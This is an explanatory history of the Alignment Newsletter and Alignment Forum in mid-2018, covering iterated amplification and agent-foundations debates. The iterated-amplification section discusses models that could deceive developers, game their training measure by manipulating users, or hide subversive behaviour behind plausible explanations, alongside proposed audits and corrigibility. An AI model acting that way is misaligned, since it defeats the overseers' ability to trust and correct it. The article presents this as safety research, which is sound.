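# The Alignment Newsletter from July to September 2018

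## What were the Alignment Newsletter and the Alignment Forum in the summer of 2018?

The Alignment Newsletter was a weekly email digest of research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what the people who build and use them want. Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, summarised the week's papers and blog posts and gave his opinion of most of them. The first issue went out on 9 April 2018. On 10 July, the team behind the discussion site LessWrong announced the beta of the Alignment Forum, a separate site for researchers in the same field. All but the first two of the thirteen issues from #13 (2 July) to #25 (24 September) appeared during that beta.

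### How the newsletter began

According to the introduction to his talk *What's been happening in AI alignment?*, Shah began his doctorate on program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs. He then became convinced that building safe AI was important, and at the start of his fourth year he moved to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an alignment research group at Berkeley.

At CHAI, Shah wrote a weekly email for his colleagues about new work on alignment. Because they found it useful, he opened it to the public in April 2018. He later added public versions of five of the internal emails, which covered about two months. The first public issue had two recipients, Shah and a test reader. A week later, after he had announced the newsletter, it had 141 recipients.

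He estimated that each issue took him about 15 hours. In the early months, only four or five of those hours were extra work, since he was new to the field and wanted to read most of the material anyway. He later suggested that people think of him as maintaining a giant spreadsheet of alignment papers and incidentally sending out a list of the changes every week. He mainly wanted to tell researchers what to read outside their own area. Over time he wrote longer summaries so that readers could often skip the original.

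### What an issue contained

*Alignment Newsletter #13* (Shah, 2018) opened by highlighting OpenAI Five, a team of neural networks that played the video game Dota 2, and a long FAQ on the research agenda of Paul Christiano, who originated the training scheme now known as iterated amplification. It then covered categories including technical agendas, iterated amplification, agent foundations (theoretical work on what it means to reason and act well), learning human intent, and preventing bad behaviour. Issues also covered general progress in machine learning and news such as prizes and job openings.

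A full entry had a summary followed by a paragraph that began "My opinion". For example, an entry in #13 summarized Jon Gauthier's argument that most safety research concerns systems somewhat stronger than today's but built in similar ways, and that a change in how people build AI could make all of it useless. Gauthier compared this research to clearing away horse manure, a serious health hazard in nineteenth-century cities. The car made that work irrelevant and brought pollution and traffic accidents instead. In his opinion paragraph, Shah accepted the argument but said he did this kind of research anyway, because the research would matter a great deal if powerful AI arrived soon, and he knew of no other approach with a much better chance of helping if AI arrived late.

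Many entries were much shorter. In #13, all four posts under technical agendas have both a summary and an opinion, but only one of the four items under learning human intent does. The other three list only a title and authors, and the agent-foundations section contains only titles. A year later, Shah explained that he often left out good agent-foundations work because he found it hard to understand. So a missing summary is little indication of how much a post mattered, at least in that category. When he did cover such work, he often wrote that he was confused or that it wasn't his area.

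He also highlighted work outside safety research. He led #16 with Seedbank, a Google collection of machine-learning examples that anyone could run in a browser. Shah (2018) led *Alignment Newsletter #23* with a blog post by Vitchyr Pong and Ashvin Nair about robots that practise reaching goals they generate themselves. One highlight of #24 was a Google contest to build an image classifier that never confidently mistakes a bicycle for a bird, even when an attacker chooses the picture.

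LessWrong's archive of Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* (2018) has a net score from readers' votes and a comment count for each issue:

| Issue | Week of (2018) | Score | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| #13 | 2 July | 70 | 12 |
| #14 | 9 July | 14 | 0 |
| #15 | 16 July | 42 | 0 |
| #16 | 23 July | 42 | 0 |
| #17 | 30 July | 32 | 0 |
| #18 | 6 August | 17 | 0 |
| #19 | 13 August | 18 | 0 |
| #20 | 20 August | 12 | 2 |
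| #21 | 27 August | 25 | 0 |
| #22 | 3 September | 18 | 0 |
| #23 | 10 September | 16 | 0 |
| #24 | 17 September | 10 | 6 |
| #25 | 24 September | 18 | 3 |

That makes 23 comments in thirteen weeks, more than half of them on #13, which LessWrong's editors had promoted. The small number of comments puzzled Shah. His best guess was that he mostly told readers things they hadn't known but agreed with once they read them, and he worried that they might not be learning much that way.

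### Some vocabulary

Shah wrote for people who already knew the field's jargon, such as "reinforcement learning" and "reward function". In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a score, and adjusts itself to score higher next time. The reward function is the rule that produces the score. Much alignment research starts from the fact that the program learns to do well under the rule its designers wrote, which may not be the one they intended.

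A utility function also assigns numbers to outcomes, but it comes from the theory of rational choice. It ranks every possible outcome, and an idealised agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. It is easy to confuse with a reward function. A program trained with a reward for winning at chess might learn many good chess habits without having anything inside it that ranks states of the world.

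Shah often referred to this difference. In #13 he wrote that he did not expect powerful AI systems to look as if they were explicitly maximising a utility function, and that damage to one part of such a system would probably make it perform worse without making it dangerous. Much agent-foundations work assumed the opposite. Looking back after a year, he named his opposition to the "Bostrom/Yudkowsky paradigm" as the clearest example of a big idea he kept repeating. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky had done the most to describe the danger as a single superintelligent agent pursuing a goal. Shah doubted this premise when he gave his opinions on theoretical posts, and he was usually open about it.

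### The beta of the Alignment Forum

Before July 2018, the most technical discussion took place on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum (agentfoundations.org), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had built. The site was awkward to maintain, new researchers found it hard to join, and it served one school of thought, agent foundations. The LessWrong team and the people who ran the old forum spent several months planning a replacement that would use LessWrong's code and also include researchers with other approaches.

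The Alignment Forum was meant to be semi-private, with discussions that outsiders could read. A few administrators invited members, and only members could post or comment on the forum. Every post and member's comment was also copied to LessWrong, where anyone could reply. Those replies stayed on LessWrong unless an administrator chose one to appear on the forum as well. The writer of a chosen comment could then vote on the forum, but not necessarily post.

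LessWrong already gave its users "karma", a running total of the votes on their writing. The forum kept a second total that counted only votes from people with standing on the forum, to show what technical researchers thought of an idea. The plan was for forum pages to show only this second score and for LessWrong to show both, with the forum's score in smaller type.

The first person to reply to the announcement complained about this. He hated the "explicit status stratification" and asked the team to at least hide ordinary users' lower status from them, though he rather liked the idea of LessWrong as a bundle of special-interest sites. Another reader asked whether forum authors would ever see LessWrong users' replies. The team had not decided, but it reported that forum posters wanted the outside comments to be easier to find. That is some evidence that members valued the separation from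 LessWrong less than the team had expected. Mathematicians complained that the new editor mangled their equations. One found that editing a copy of a formula silently changed the original, and said it had made him doubt his sanity.

Readers also wondered why the new site had so many posts on its first day. MIRI was then running its summer fellows programme, and the fellows had spent the day turning ideas into blog posts for the forum. A similar day the year before had produced about two posts, so nobody had planned for so many. Several readers said that the organisers should have spread the posts out, and one found so much at once very hard to digest. The fellows also commented on one another's work less than the organisers had hoped.

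The following week, in #15, Shah sorted some of the fellows' posts into his usual categories and put at least nineteen more in a section of their own. He warned that he had read these less carefully than usual, partly because there were so many and partly because they were rougher than typical posts. Issues #13 and #14 came out before all this, though they are now on the forum too.

### What members wanted, and the launch

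The team surveyed the people it had invited to the beta, and 34 answered. It asked them how often they would want to see each type of content if they saw one post a day, on a scale where 1 meant once a year, 4 meant every week or two, and 5 meant a third of all posts. New theoretical research of the kind that MIRI or CHAI produced averaged 4.4, new machine-learning research of the OpenAI or DeepMind kind averaged 4.2, and informal discussion of research methods and background assumptions averaged 4.1. Forecasts of when general AI might arrive averaged 2.2. Attempts to explain or summarise existing research, which would include a newsletter, averaged 3.7, or a little less often than every week or two.

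The sample is small and consists of people the team had already picked. Still, the people invited to a forum that grew out of an agent-foundations site wanted machine-learning work almost as much as theory. The link to LessWrong also bothered few of them. They rated whether it would make them contribute more or less on a scale from 0 to 6, where 3 meant no difference. The median was 3 and the mean was 3.7, and only one person answered below 3.

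The Alignment Forum officially launched on 29 October, a month after newsletter #25. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Oliver Habryka, LessWrong's lead developer, wrote that the site would replace MIRI's old forum, whose posts the team had imported. He put much of his emphasis on newcomers, for whom the team had arranged three introductory series, to run at about a post a day: one on embedded agency (the problems of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about), one on iterated amplification, and one on value learning, which Shah was compiling himself. Shah welcomed the launch in *Alignment Newsletter 31*. He wrote that he would probably have ended up highlighting every post in the three series, since they were meant to teach key ideas, but decided against it. The forum then had between 50 and 100 members, and the team planned to add others gradually.

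### Readers, and the end of the newsletter

The newsletter's audience was already larger than that. It had 328 subscribers at #14 and 590 at #19, and Shah could trace much of the rise to other people's recommendations. On 23 July the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage listed it on Twitter among his favourite newsletters, and 112 people signed up within the week. The popular blog Slate Star Codex mentioned it on 30 July. Two days later LessWrong's editors "curated" #13, which meant featuring it prominently. Habryka thought that issue a particularly good starting point and collected all the issues into one series. The *August 2018 EA Newsletter* (2018), a mailing for the effective altruism movement, also recommended Shah's newsletter.

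The newsletter had 889 subscribers by April 2019. Shah estimated that 100 to 200 researchers in technical AI safety, strategy and policy might subscribe, so most of his readers must have been from outside that group, and he didn't know who they were. He picked 25 subscribers at random and looked them up. Six were researchers with no visible interest in catastrophic risk from AI, and he couldn't easily find another five. He believed that nearly everyone in the field read the newsletter, so he also considered the risk that they might all pick up the same mistake from it. He decided the risk was small because the newsletter covered so many ideas that no single one stood out.

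A reader asked him that spring whether his judgements held up over time. He answered that they were becoming more stable, mainly because he had still been new to the field when he started, so his opinions from summer 2018 belong to the early, less stable period.

Other people gradually took over parts of the work. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) reported eight active summarisers, who could all be paid if they wished, and a separate publisher. The newsletter had more than 2,600 subscribers by May 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* entry, but by then it no longer came out weekly. Shah titled #172 "Sorry for the long hiatus!" The last issue, #173, was about DeepMind's language models, and its audio version in Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* is dated 21 July 2022.

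The Alignment Forum outlasted the newsletter and was still publishing new research in 2025, with copies on LessWrong as before. Shah later joined DeepMind's AGI safety team.

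## What did the newsletter report about iterated amplification?

Iterated amplification is Paul Christiano's proposal for training AI systems on tasks that people can neither do nor judge by themselves. In 2018 it was usually called iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA. In July Shah listed three pieces by people other than Christiano: the FAQ from #13, a comment on how far the scheme resembles a famous Go program, and a progress report from a nonprofit that was studying how people split up hard questions. Christiano had answered a long critique in the spring, and in October he and two colleagues published experiments.

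### How the scheme works

Training a system requires feedback on its performance. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sorted tasks by where that feedback could come from. A computer can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph. But nobody can reliably judge from the designs alone which of two transit systems will serve a city better, and waiting to find out could take ten years. In practice, developers choose something measurable that usually correlates with what they want, such as user satisfaction. If they train a system hard enough on that measure, it may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

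Christiano's idea was to let a person use the AI system as a team of assistants. In the first step, called amplification, the person splits a hard question into easier subquestions, gives each one to a copy of the current model, and combines the answers. The team is slower than the model alone but should give better answers. In the second step, called distillation, developers train a model to give the team's answer directly, without splitting the question. The person then gets copies of this better model, and the cycle repeats. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of the scheme, summarizes it as Aₙ₊₁ = Distil(Amplify(H, Aₙ)), where H is the human and Aₙ is the model after n rounds.

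One test task in the October paper used permutations, and a small example shows how the cycle works. A permutation is a rule that sends each item in a set to an item in the same set, with no two going to the same one. Suppose the rule sends 1 to 4, 4 to 2, 2 to 7, 7 to 5, and 5 back to 1, and the question is where 1 ends up after eight applications. The person can look up a single move, but will take only two actions per question.

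| Round | Question | First half | Second half | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apply the rule twice to 1 | Look up 1: 4 | Look up 4: 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Apply it 4 times to 1 | Ask for twice from 1: 2 | Ask for twice from 2: 5 | 5 |
| 3 | Apply it 8 times to 1 | Ask for 4 times from 1: 5 | Ask for 4 times from 5: 7 | 7 |

After round 1, developers train the model on answers like the one in the last column, for every starting number. The model can therefore apply the rule twice in one go in round 2, and four times in round 3. People could do this without a model, but eight applications would take seven people (one at the top, two below, and four at the bottom looking up moves), and 32 applications would take 31. With a trained model, one person making two requests is always enough.

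Mistakes can spread in the same way. If the model gets one in twenty of the four-step questions wrong, the person will get about one in ten of the eight-step questions wrong, because both four-step answers have to be right.

The scheme depends on two conditions. Each step has to preserve alignment: if the person and the model are both trying to help, the team they form must be trying to help too, and so must the model that learns from the team. And repeating the steps has to lead to high capability, without a ceiling above which more splitting no longer helps. (The scheme also has to cost about as much as less careful methods, or developers will use those.)

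The permutation example can only illustrate the condition about capability, because its question has a right answer that doesn't depend on anyone's values. In the transit example, the person might ask the copies about usefulness, costs and risks, and would then have to decide how much each matters. Christiano and colleagues hoped the model would learn such value judgements along with the skill.

### Does alignment survive each round?

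Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted it. In #7, dated 21 May, Shah summarised Yudkowsky's objections along with Christiano's replies.

Yudkowsky began by arguing that good parts don't necessarily make a good whole. In John Searle's thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules that produce sensible Chinese replies. If the room as a whole can understand Chinese when the man doesn't, then a huge bureaucracy of well-meaning people who each see one small piece of the work can pursue a goal that none of them understands. Christiano replied that he wasn't relying on good parts to make a good whole. He thought systems become misaligned because something in them optimises for the wrong thing, so he wanted to begin with weak agents that don't do this and combine them in ways that don't introduce it.

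Yudkowsky was attracted to the scheme's use of imitation because an exact copy of a trustworthy person would be just as trustworthy. But he expected exact imitation to be harder than building something smarter than people. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. If the copy is good but not exact, the usual problem with reinforcement learning returns. Developers can easily check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it's much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send phone signals. Christiano agreed that exact imitation was implausible. He wanted a smarter overseer to inspect the workings of the weaker model, and separate methods for finding the situations in which the model would behave worst.

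Yudkowsky also worried that a neural network powerful enough to imitate people well might deceive its developers, who would have no reason to trust it yet. Christiano had once suggested training a million predictors, comparing their predictions, and throwing out those that were wrong about real people. Yudkowsky estimated that this might take 14 million samples for each bad predictor, with each sample requiring a person to think for a day. Christiano thought better mathematics could greatly reduce that number. He had become pessimistic about large groups of predictors anyway, and now preferred verification and tools for seeing inside a model. He accepted that a millionfold slowdown would be fatal, and thought even a tenfold slowdown would be nearly fatal.

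Shah was somewhat optimistic that overseers could do this job if they had strong tools for seeing inside models. He was much less optimistic if the scheme also needed verification, which he didn't expect to work for very large systems.

Six weeks later, in #13, he recommended Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018) without summarising it, because it was long and covered so much. Zhu, who posted as zhukeepa, had checked it with Christiano, who found serious errors in earlier drafts but endorsed the final version as a reasonable account of his views.

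Zhu wanted to correct the common belief that the scheme consists only of repeated imitation, as in the permutation example. Imitation mainly gets each new model started. Overseers then reward the model for actions they approve of, roughly as if they rated each action from 1 to 5 when they saw it. Zhu thought this required much less of the model than learning human values in full, since even a vague understanding of people is enough to know that they disapprove of being killed or manipulated.

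A model could learn to look good while doing something else, so the overseers also train it to explain its actions in as much detail as they like. Occasionally, they pick an explanation at random, check it very thoroughly, and punish the model severely if they find anything subversive. Zhu compared this to a tax audit. The amplified team does the checking, and it should be able to because a distilled model is always weaker than the team it learned from. Zhu described the process as two steps forward and one step back.

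This answers Yudkowsky better than imitation alone, but it works only if the model's explanations match what goes on inside it. Zhu admitted that nothing guaranteed this, but argued that honesty would probably be the easiest way for the model to earn its reward if the audits were thorough and frequent enough. Getting understandable descriptions of what a model is doing was an unsolved problem, and Christiano was working on it more than on any other part of the plan.

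Zhu also agreed that a team of helpful agents could go wrong. If one group decides to raise YouTube's revenue by increasing views, another may raise the number by counting every view three times. Small distortions could also build up over a hundred layers of delegation. Christiano's answer was to aim for "corrigibility", which here means that the model is extremely cautious about whether it is helping and asks when it is unsure. He believed corrigibility has a simple core, and a system with enough of it will try to become more corrigible. He would be far more pessimistic about the whole plan if this were wrong.

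Christiano and others had often compared iterated amplification to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program that learned Go by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero searches through possible continuations of a game (amplification) and trains a neural network to predict what the search will find (distillation). In July, Alex Mennen's *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* (2018) considered what alignment might mean for a Go program. A program is aligned but not very capable if it tries to win and plays badly, and capable but misaligned if it skilfully steers the game towards positions it wrongly rates as good. AlphaGo Zero is slightly misaligned in this way whenever its network misjudges a position, but the search also exposes and corrects the misjudgement. Training the network on the search results then loses some skill and some alignment, and the program improves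 because the search gains more than the training loses.

Mennen concluded that distillation doesn't have to preserve alignment perfectly, as long as the next round of amplification restores it. This is a more realistic target than perfect preservation, but it is also where the comparison with AlphaGo Zero is weakest. AlphaGo Zero can correct its mistakes because the rules of Go determine who won, whereas iterated amplification has only a person combining answers. Christiano and colleagues named this lack of an outside objective as the key difference between their method and those used in Go programs.

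### Can people split up hard problems?

Yudkowsky's remaining objection was about capability. He couldn't see how a chain of agents who each live for one day, starting with only arithmetic and getting no further than algebra, would ever invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that requires a real understanding of calculus. The agents might manage it by blindly following the steps of some larger program, but then their good intentions would have no effect on what the program did. Christiano thought that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far people can split up thinking, and that experiments on simple tasks could settle the question. Shah had a weak intuition that many important tasks can't easily be split up, and he also hoped that experiments would show whether they can.

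Zhu gave the theoretical case for Christiano's side. Christiano's ideal is HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), in which a person can put questions to copies of themselves, who can put questions to further copies, and so on without end. Zhu argued that this tree of copies can do whatever one person could do with unlimited time, and that people underestimate how much that is. If someone with an IQ of 180 could prove Fermat's Last Theorem from arithmetic in 2,000 years, and each 20-point drop in IQ made progress 100 times slower, then someone with an IQ of 120 would need 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or two billion.

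The multiplication is correct, but Zhu assumed an exchange rate of 100 to 1, and Yudkowsky had objected that some steps might be impossible at any rate. Zhu also conceded that some skills are hard to split up. Translators, for example, can't explain much of what they do, and an amplified system might have to rely on statistical patterns that it can't break down any further.

Ought was using people to test whether difficult questions can be answered by splitting them into small pieces. In this approach, which it called "factored cognition", individuals answer the pieces without knowing the big picture. Ought's *2018 07 16 progress update* (2018) described two prototypes, a web app named Mosaic for building trees of questions and answers, and a command-line tool named Patchwork. Shah reported in #16 that Ought had not yet found a question on which splitting seemed to make no progress at all,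 which made it slightly more optimistic. Ought had also become more confident that splitting takes a great deal of work, so useful experiments would need some automation by machine learning.

The encouraging finding was weak evidence because it came from informal trials in which one person built the whole tree. That person knew the original question, while most people in Christiano's scheme wouldn't. Ought knew this and wrote that it should already have run experiments with several people. It planned some with about five participants for the next two months. Factored cognition was still its focus at the end of the year, according to Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018).

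Ought's later tests with groups had mixed results. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation* reported an experiment in which participants judged single steps of an argument. The method caught some invalid arguments by picking out an implausible step, but the participants disagreed a lot about which steps were valid. Ought called the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. A scheme that stacks many rounds of such judgements would need much more agreement, or a way to correct for disagreement. According to Zhu, Christiano's plan includes one way to do this, which is to combine many answers from agents that are right perhaps 80% of the time until the result is almost always right.

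### The October 2018 experiments

Christiano and his colleagues tested the narrower question of whether a model could learn from a team that includes copies of itself, when the quality of the team's answers keeps changing and there is no outside score to show which answers are right.

They ran the steps of the cycle side by side instead of in rounds. One process recorded how H split questions and combined the answers, and another trained a second model to predict what H would do, so that H had to do much less. This stand-in then worked with copies of the main model to answer many more questions, and the main model trained on those answers. H was not a person here but a hand-written program, with a different method of splitting for each of five tasks:

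| Task | Question | Calls to the splitting program |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after many applications of a rule? | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable that depends on other variables? | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group that contains this point? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps separate two points in a network? | 24,000 |
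| Wildcard search | What is the sum of the values of all strings that fit a pattern? | 10,000 |

For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained models by supervised learning, which gives the model the correct answers. Both methods started with small problems and moved on to larger ones. Amplification solved all five tasks without being given the correct answers to the hard questions. It took at most modestly more training steps than supervised learning, and about twice as much computation per question. Supervised learning used tens of millions of correct answers, whereas amplification used the 6,000 to 24,000 calls per task shown in the table.

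That last comparison makes amplification look better than it should, because the splitting program already contained a complete procedure for each task. Still, the model learned from its own half-trained copies without stalling or collapsing, which had been a reasonable worry. The finished model also doesn't have to split questions the way H does. Developers use the splitting only to produce training data, so the model can find a quicker method of its own.

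Christiano and his colleagues acknowledged that much remained untested. The experiments did not show whether people can split up real tasks, or whether a model could learn to imitate the messy way they would do it. A computer could check the answers to all five tasks, but the scheme is meant for tasks whose answers a computer can't check. The models learned by copying answers, although the researchers expected many real uses to involve learning a reward function from the team and training a model to score well on it. Someone would also have to choose practice questions broad enough to cover every subquestion that might come up.

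They defended the assumption about splitting mainly by comparison with human organisations, which often do better than individuals. Copies of a model should be easier to manage than employees, since they have no office politics, and they can work one after another. The teamwork also doesn't have to be efficient, because the model still has something to learn from ten copies that together do only 10% better than one.

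The experiments are much stronger evidence about capability than about alignment. Finding a shortest path doesn't involve human values, and the experiments didn't include the kind of audits that Zhu had described. Shah called the paper his new favourite explanation of iterated amplification, but warned that it covered one training method and left out much of Christiano's thinking.

### Later versions of the idea

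Other people later used iterated amplification in their own plans, including many of the approaches in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). The simplest of these, "imitative amplification", repeatedly trains a model M to imitate Amp(M), a human who answers questions with M's help. The version in the overview also has Amp(M) inspect M whenever the target of the imitation changes, which keeps the oversight that Zhu had complained people left out.

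By 2025 some researchers were training models without a human in the process. In *RLSR* (2025), short for reinforcement learning from self reward, the model supplies its own reward. The paper cites the October 2018 experiments and newer work on language models that improve by breaking problems down recursively, though a citation is little evidence of influence. Its method differs greatly from that of Christiano and his colleagues, who kept a person in the process because, for the tasks they cared about, a good answer was defined only by how that person combined the subanswers. A model that rewards itself needs another source for that definition.

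Distillation still has the weakness that Yudkowsky described with his Rubik's Cube. The UK AI Security Institute warns in *Learning Theory*, a page of its research agenda, that a model can do well on its training measure and still act unsafely in a different setting. The institute lists unfamiliar inputs, hostile prompts and failures of human oversight among the possible causes. A model that copies a trustworthy team almost perfectly in training could fail for any of these reasons.

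## Which agent-foundations posts did it summarise, and how do they relate to Embedded Agency?

Some of the theoretical posts Shah summarised that summer argued that alignment needs a theory of reasoning and action. Others worked through small puzzles about belief, value and choice. MIRI researchers Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski wrote several of the posts. On 29 October, the day the Alignment Forum launched, they began publishing Embedded Agency, a sequence that explained why puzzles of this kind might matter.

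### The case for theory

Garrabrant's *Optimization Amplifies* (2018) opens by asking whether any number larger than 1 can be written with only the digits 0 and 1 in every base from 2 to 6. The number 82,000 works in bases 2 to 5, but nobody had found one that also works in base 6 among numbers of up to 2,000 digits, and by a rough estimate one is very unlikely to exist. A scientist would answer no, while a mathematician would call the problem open. Garrabrant thought that anyone who just wanted the right answer should listen to the scientist.

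He thought alignment was different because of optimisation, which means searching through many options and keeping an extreme one. A number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has about a 0.003% chance of exceeding 4. (Garrabrant gave 0.006%, which also counts numbers below −4.) But if you draw a million numbers and keep the largest, it will almost certainly exceed 4. On average about 32 of the million will, and the chance that none does is less than one in 50 trillion.

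Strong optimisation also magnifies small errors in the target. If you draw ten random numbers between 0 and 1 and keep the one furthest from 0.499, it will probably lie near one end or the other, and changing 0.499 to 0.501 makes little difference. With a huge number of draws, the number furthest from 0.499 is almost always next to 1, because 1 is slightly further from 0.499 than 0 is, while the number furthest from 0.501 is almost always next to 0. Garrabrant wanted to understand AI systems as well as engineers understand steam engines and rockets, but he did not demand certainty that a system is safe.

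One reader later objected that the number puzzle undermines his argument, since even a superintelligence can't make a number exist. That is fair, but the objection doesn't apply to the bell curve example. Designers would still have to know which of their assumptions a powerful search could break.

Shah accepted the argument for a superintelligence. But he wrote that people optimise against one another all the time and keep each other in check without deeply understanding how minds work, and that perhaps they could go on doing so as AI improved. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied in the comments that securing software against people already takes the same approach as securing it against a superintelligence, though failures against people usually do much less harm. Shah agreed, and said his doubt came from his view, which he couldn't yet justify, that real AI systems won't look like utility maximisers.

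He had the same doubt about a post by Alex Zhu, who gave his own account of MIRI's research and did not speak for MIRI. People usually need a few attempts to get a complicated new plan right. Zhu wanted "zero-shot reasoning", which would justify high confidence on the first attempt, as a computer-checked proof does in mathematics. If a plan has 20 parts and its makers give each a 99.9% chance of working, they will give the whole plan a 98% chance. But if they have overlooked flaws that reduce the chances of three parts to 80% each, the plan has only about a 50% chance of working. An AI that improves itself and builds successors that do the same would face this problem repeatedly. Zhu was about 85% confident that people would need a formal theory of such reasoning before they could build a self-improving AI and know it was safe.

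Shah thought this assumed an AI with a utility function that a bad change could point in a random direction. He thought damage usually just makes a system perform worse, and cited a serious bug that hadn't stopped OpenAI's Dota bots from learning to beat people. An AI could also test a change on a copy of itself and undo it if necessary. A commenter brought up Eurisko, an early self-modifying program that sometimes damaged itself so badly that its programmer had to restart it.

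Zhu answered that he worried less about random changes to goals than about "daemons", processes inside an AI that pursue their own aims and might suddenly exploit a small bug. Shah replied that daemons need separate research, because they can arise even in Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction with strong mathematical guarantees. Zhu said he mostly meant daemons that arise from embedded agency, which Solomonoff induction leaves out.

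Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, also in #13, was more mathematical. Will Petillo later interviewed her and introduced her as an independent researcher supported by MIRI. She wanted to define intelligence through regret, the difference between the reward an agent earns and the reward it could have earned with the best policy for its environment. A proven limit on regret guarantees performance and, if the reward reflects what people value, also guarantees alignment to some extent.

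But some mistakes are permanent. Kosoy imagined a panel with two buttons, one leading to Heaven and one to Hell, with no way to tell which is which. The right button in one version of this world is the wrong one in the other, so no agent can have low regret in both. She suggested assuming that the real world is fairly forgiving, or giving the AI a human adviser who knows which mistakes are permanent. A critic replied that people dealt with ozone-destroying chemicals by thinking, and that an adviser who doesn't understand nuclear reactors can't vet an AI's plan to build one. Kosoy answered that the adviser could keep a diary of their reasoning. An AI that learned to act like the adviser would then have to keep one too.

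Shah agreed that the stakes required high reliability, but thought there wasn't enough time for this much rigour. He also thought it unlikely that there would be only one chance to get alignment right. Three weeks later he reported that Kosoy's agenda had won the $7,500 first prize in a round of the AI Alignment Prize.

### Beliefs that change the facts

In #15 Shah summarised Garrabrant's argument that Bayesian probability, the standard mathematics of uncertain belief, covers only part of what an agent is uncertain about. Garrabrant pictured the world as a network of arrows, with the agent at one point. The agent observes the things that influence it, which are in its past, and controls the things it influences, which are in its future. Everything else is "space-like separated" from it, a term he borrowed from relativity.

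The usual defence of Bayesian probability is that anyone who departs from it could have predicted better whatever the world was like, which assumes that the facts don't depend on the person's beliefs. Garrabrant's counterexample was the sentence "You assign probability less than 1/2 to this sentence." If you give it 30%, it is true and you should have gone higher, but if you give it 70%, it is false and you should have gone lower. One commenter noted that ordinary beliefs can behave a little like this, since someone who believes they are confident may become so.

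Another commenter called the post "completely wrong at all levels", since detectives and historians use probability about the past every day. This objection mostly doesn't apply, because Garrabrant meant only the parts of the past that an agent has observed. But a different example led him to admit that he couldn't cleanly separate the known past from the unknown past. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias and you have seen some of the flips. The flips are in your past, so the bias that produced them should be too, yet you still don't know it. Shah said he knew little about the justifications for Bayesian probability, but expected any of them to fail once beliefs could affect their own truth.

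Alex Mennen, who was not at MIRI, worked out when such beliefs can still be consistent. Shah summarised Mennen's post in #23 without giving an opinion. Mennen's example was a placebo that works better the more the patient believes in it. The chance of recovery might rise smoothly from 10% for a patient sure it will fail to 90% for one sure it will work. The first patient is too pessimistic and the second too optimistic, so somewhere between them is a belief that exactly matches the chance it produces, which mathematicians call a fixed point. If there are several fixed points, the patient can "wish" by choosing the one with the best result.

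This works only if the chance changes smoothly. Garrabrant's sentence jumps from true to false at 1/2, so no belief about it is stable. Mennen also applied the idea to an agent's choices. If an agent always does what it believes it will do, every belief about its own actions comes true, so it can adopt the belief that leads to the highest expected utility.

### Where beliefs end and values begin

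Demski's post in #16 was about whether an agent's choices reveal what it believes and wants. He credited the idea to Garrabrant, who had built on work by Vladimir Nesov and, before him, Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker. Any event can be drawn as an arrow on a graph, with its probability as the horizontal distance and its probability times its value as the vertical distance. Adding the arrows of two events that can't both happen gives the arrow for their combination. The slope of an arrow is the event's expected value, so the agent picks the action with the steepest arrow.

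Within limits, you can rotate the whole graph without changing which arrow is steepest. Demski imagined a traveller who must go left or right without knowing which of two equally likely worlds they are in. The table shows his example before and after a 30-degree rotation.

| World and path | Probability before | Value before | Probability after | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left World, left path | 0.25 | 1 | 0.09 | 3.73 |
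| Left World, right path | 0.25 | −1 | 0.34 | −0.27 |
| Right World, left path | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Right World, right path | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 1.51 |

The new probabilities add up to 0.87, but rescaling them to add up to 1 doesn't change the traveller's preferences. Before the rotation, going left is worth 0.25 and going right is worth −0.25. Afterwards they are worth about 0.97 and 0.29, so the traveller still goes left. But the traveller now appears to treat going left as evidence of being in Right World, although nothing connects the path to the world.

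Shah wrote that he was confused. He commented that preferences alone can be split into two numbers in many ways, and that calling one of them "probability" doesn't make it one. Another reader preferred to justify probability by rules for consistent belief before bringing in value. Demski granted that the odd correlation was counterintuitive. Other axioms for rational choice rule the rotation out, but he considered this cheating. So if you accept Jeffrey and Bolker's axioms, the result shows that choices alone don't determine what an agent believes. Someone who can also test the agent's predictions has more evidence of its beliefs.

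### Coordination and bottle caps

In *Buridan's ass in coordination games* (2018), Jessica Taylor, posting as jessicata, proved a result about two players who want to make the same choice. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), which she wrote with Yudkowsky and colleagues while she was at MIRI, surveyed eight areas of research on learning systems.

In her game, each player picks X or Y. If both pick X they get 1 each, if both pick Y they get *u* each, and if they differ they get nothing. They can agree on a plan beforehand, but then each sees only a slightly noisy reading of *u*, which lies between 0 and 2. The obvious plan is for each player to pick Y when their reading is above 1. But when *u* is very close to 1, one player may see 0.999 and the other 1.001, so they pick differently and get nothing.

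Taylor showed that every plan in which the players choose independently has a weak spot like this. The noise makes each player's chance of picking Y change smoothly with *u*. A sensible player mostly picks X when *u* is 0 and mostly picks Y when it is 2, so at some value in between, the player's chance of picking Y is exactly one half. At that value, that player matches the other only half the time, whatever the other does. The title refers to the donkey that starves between two equally good piles of hay.

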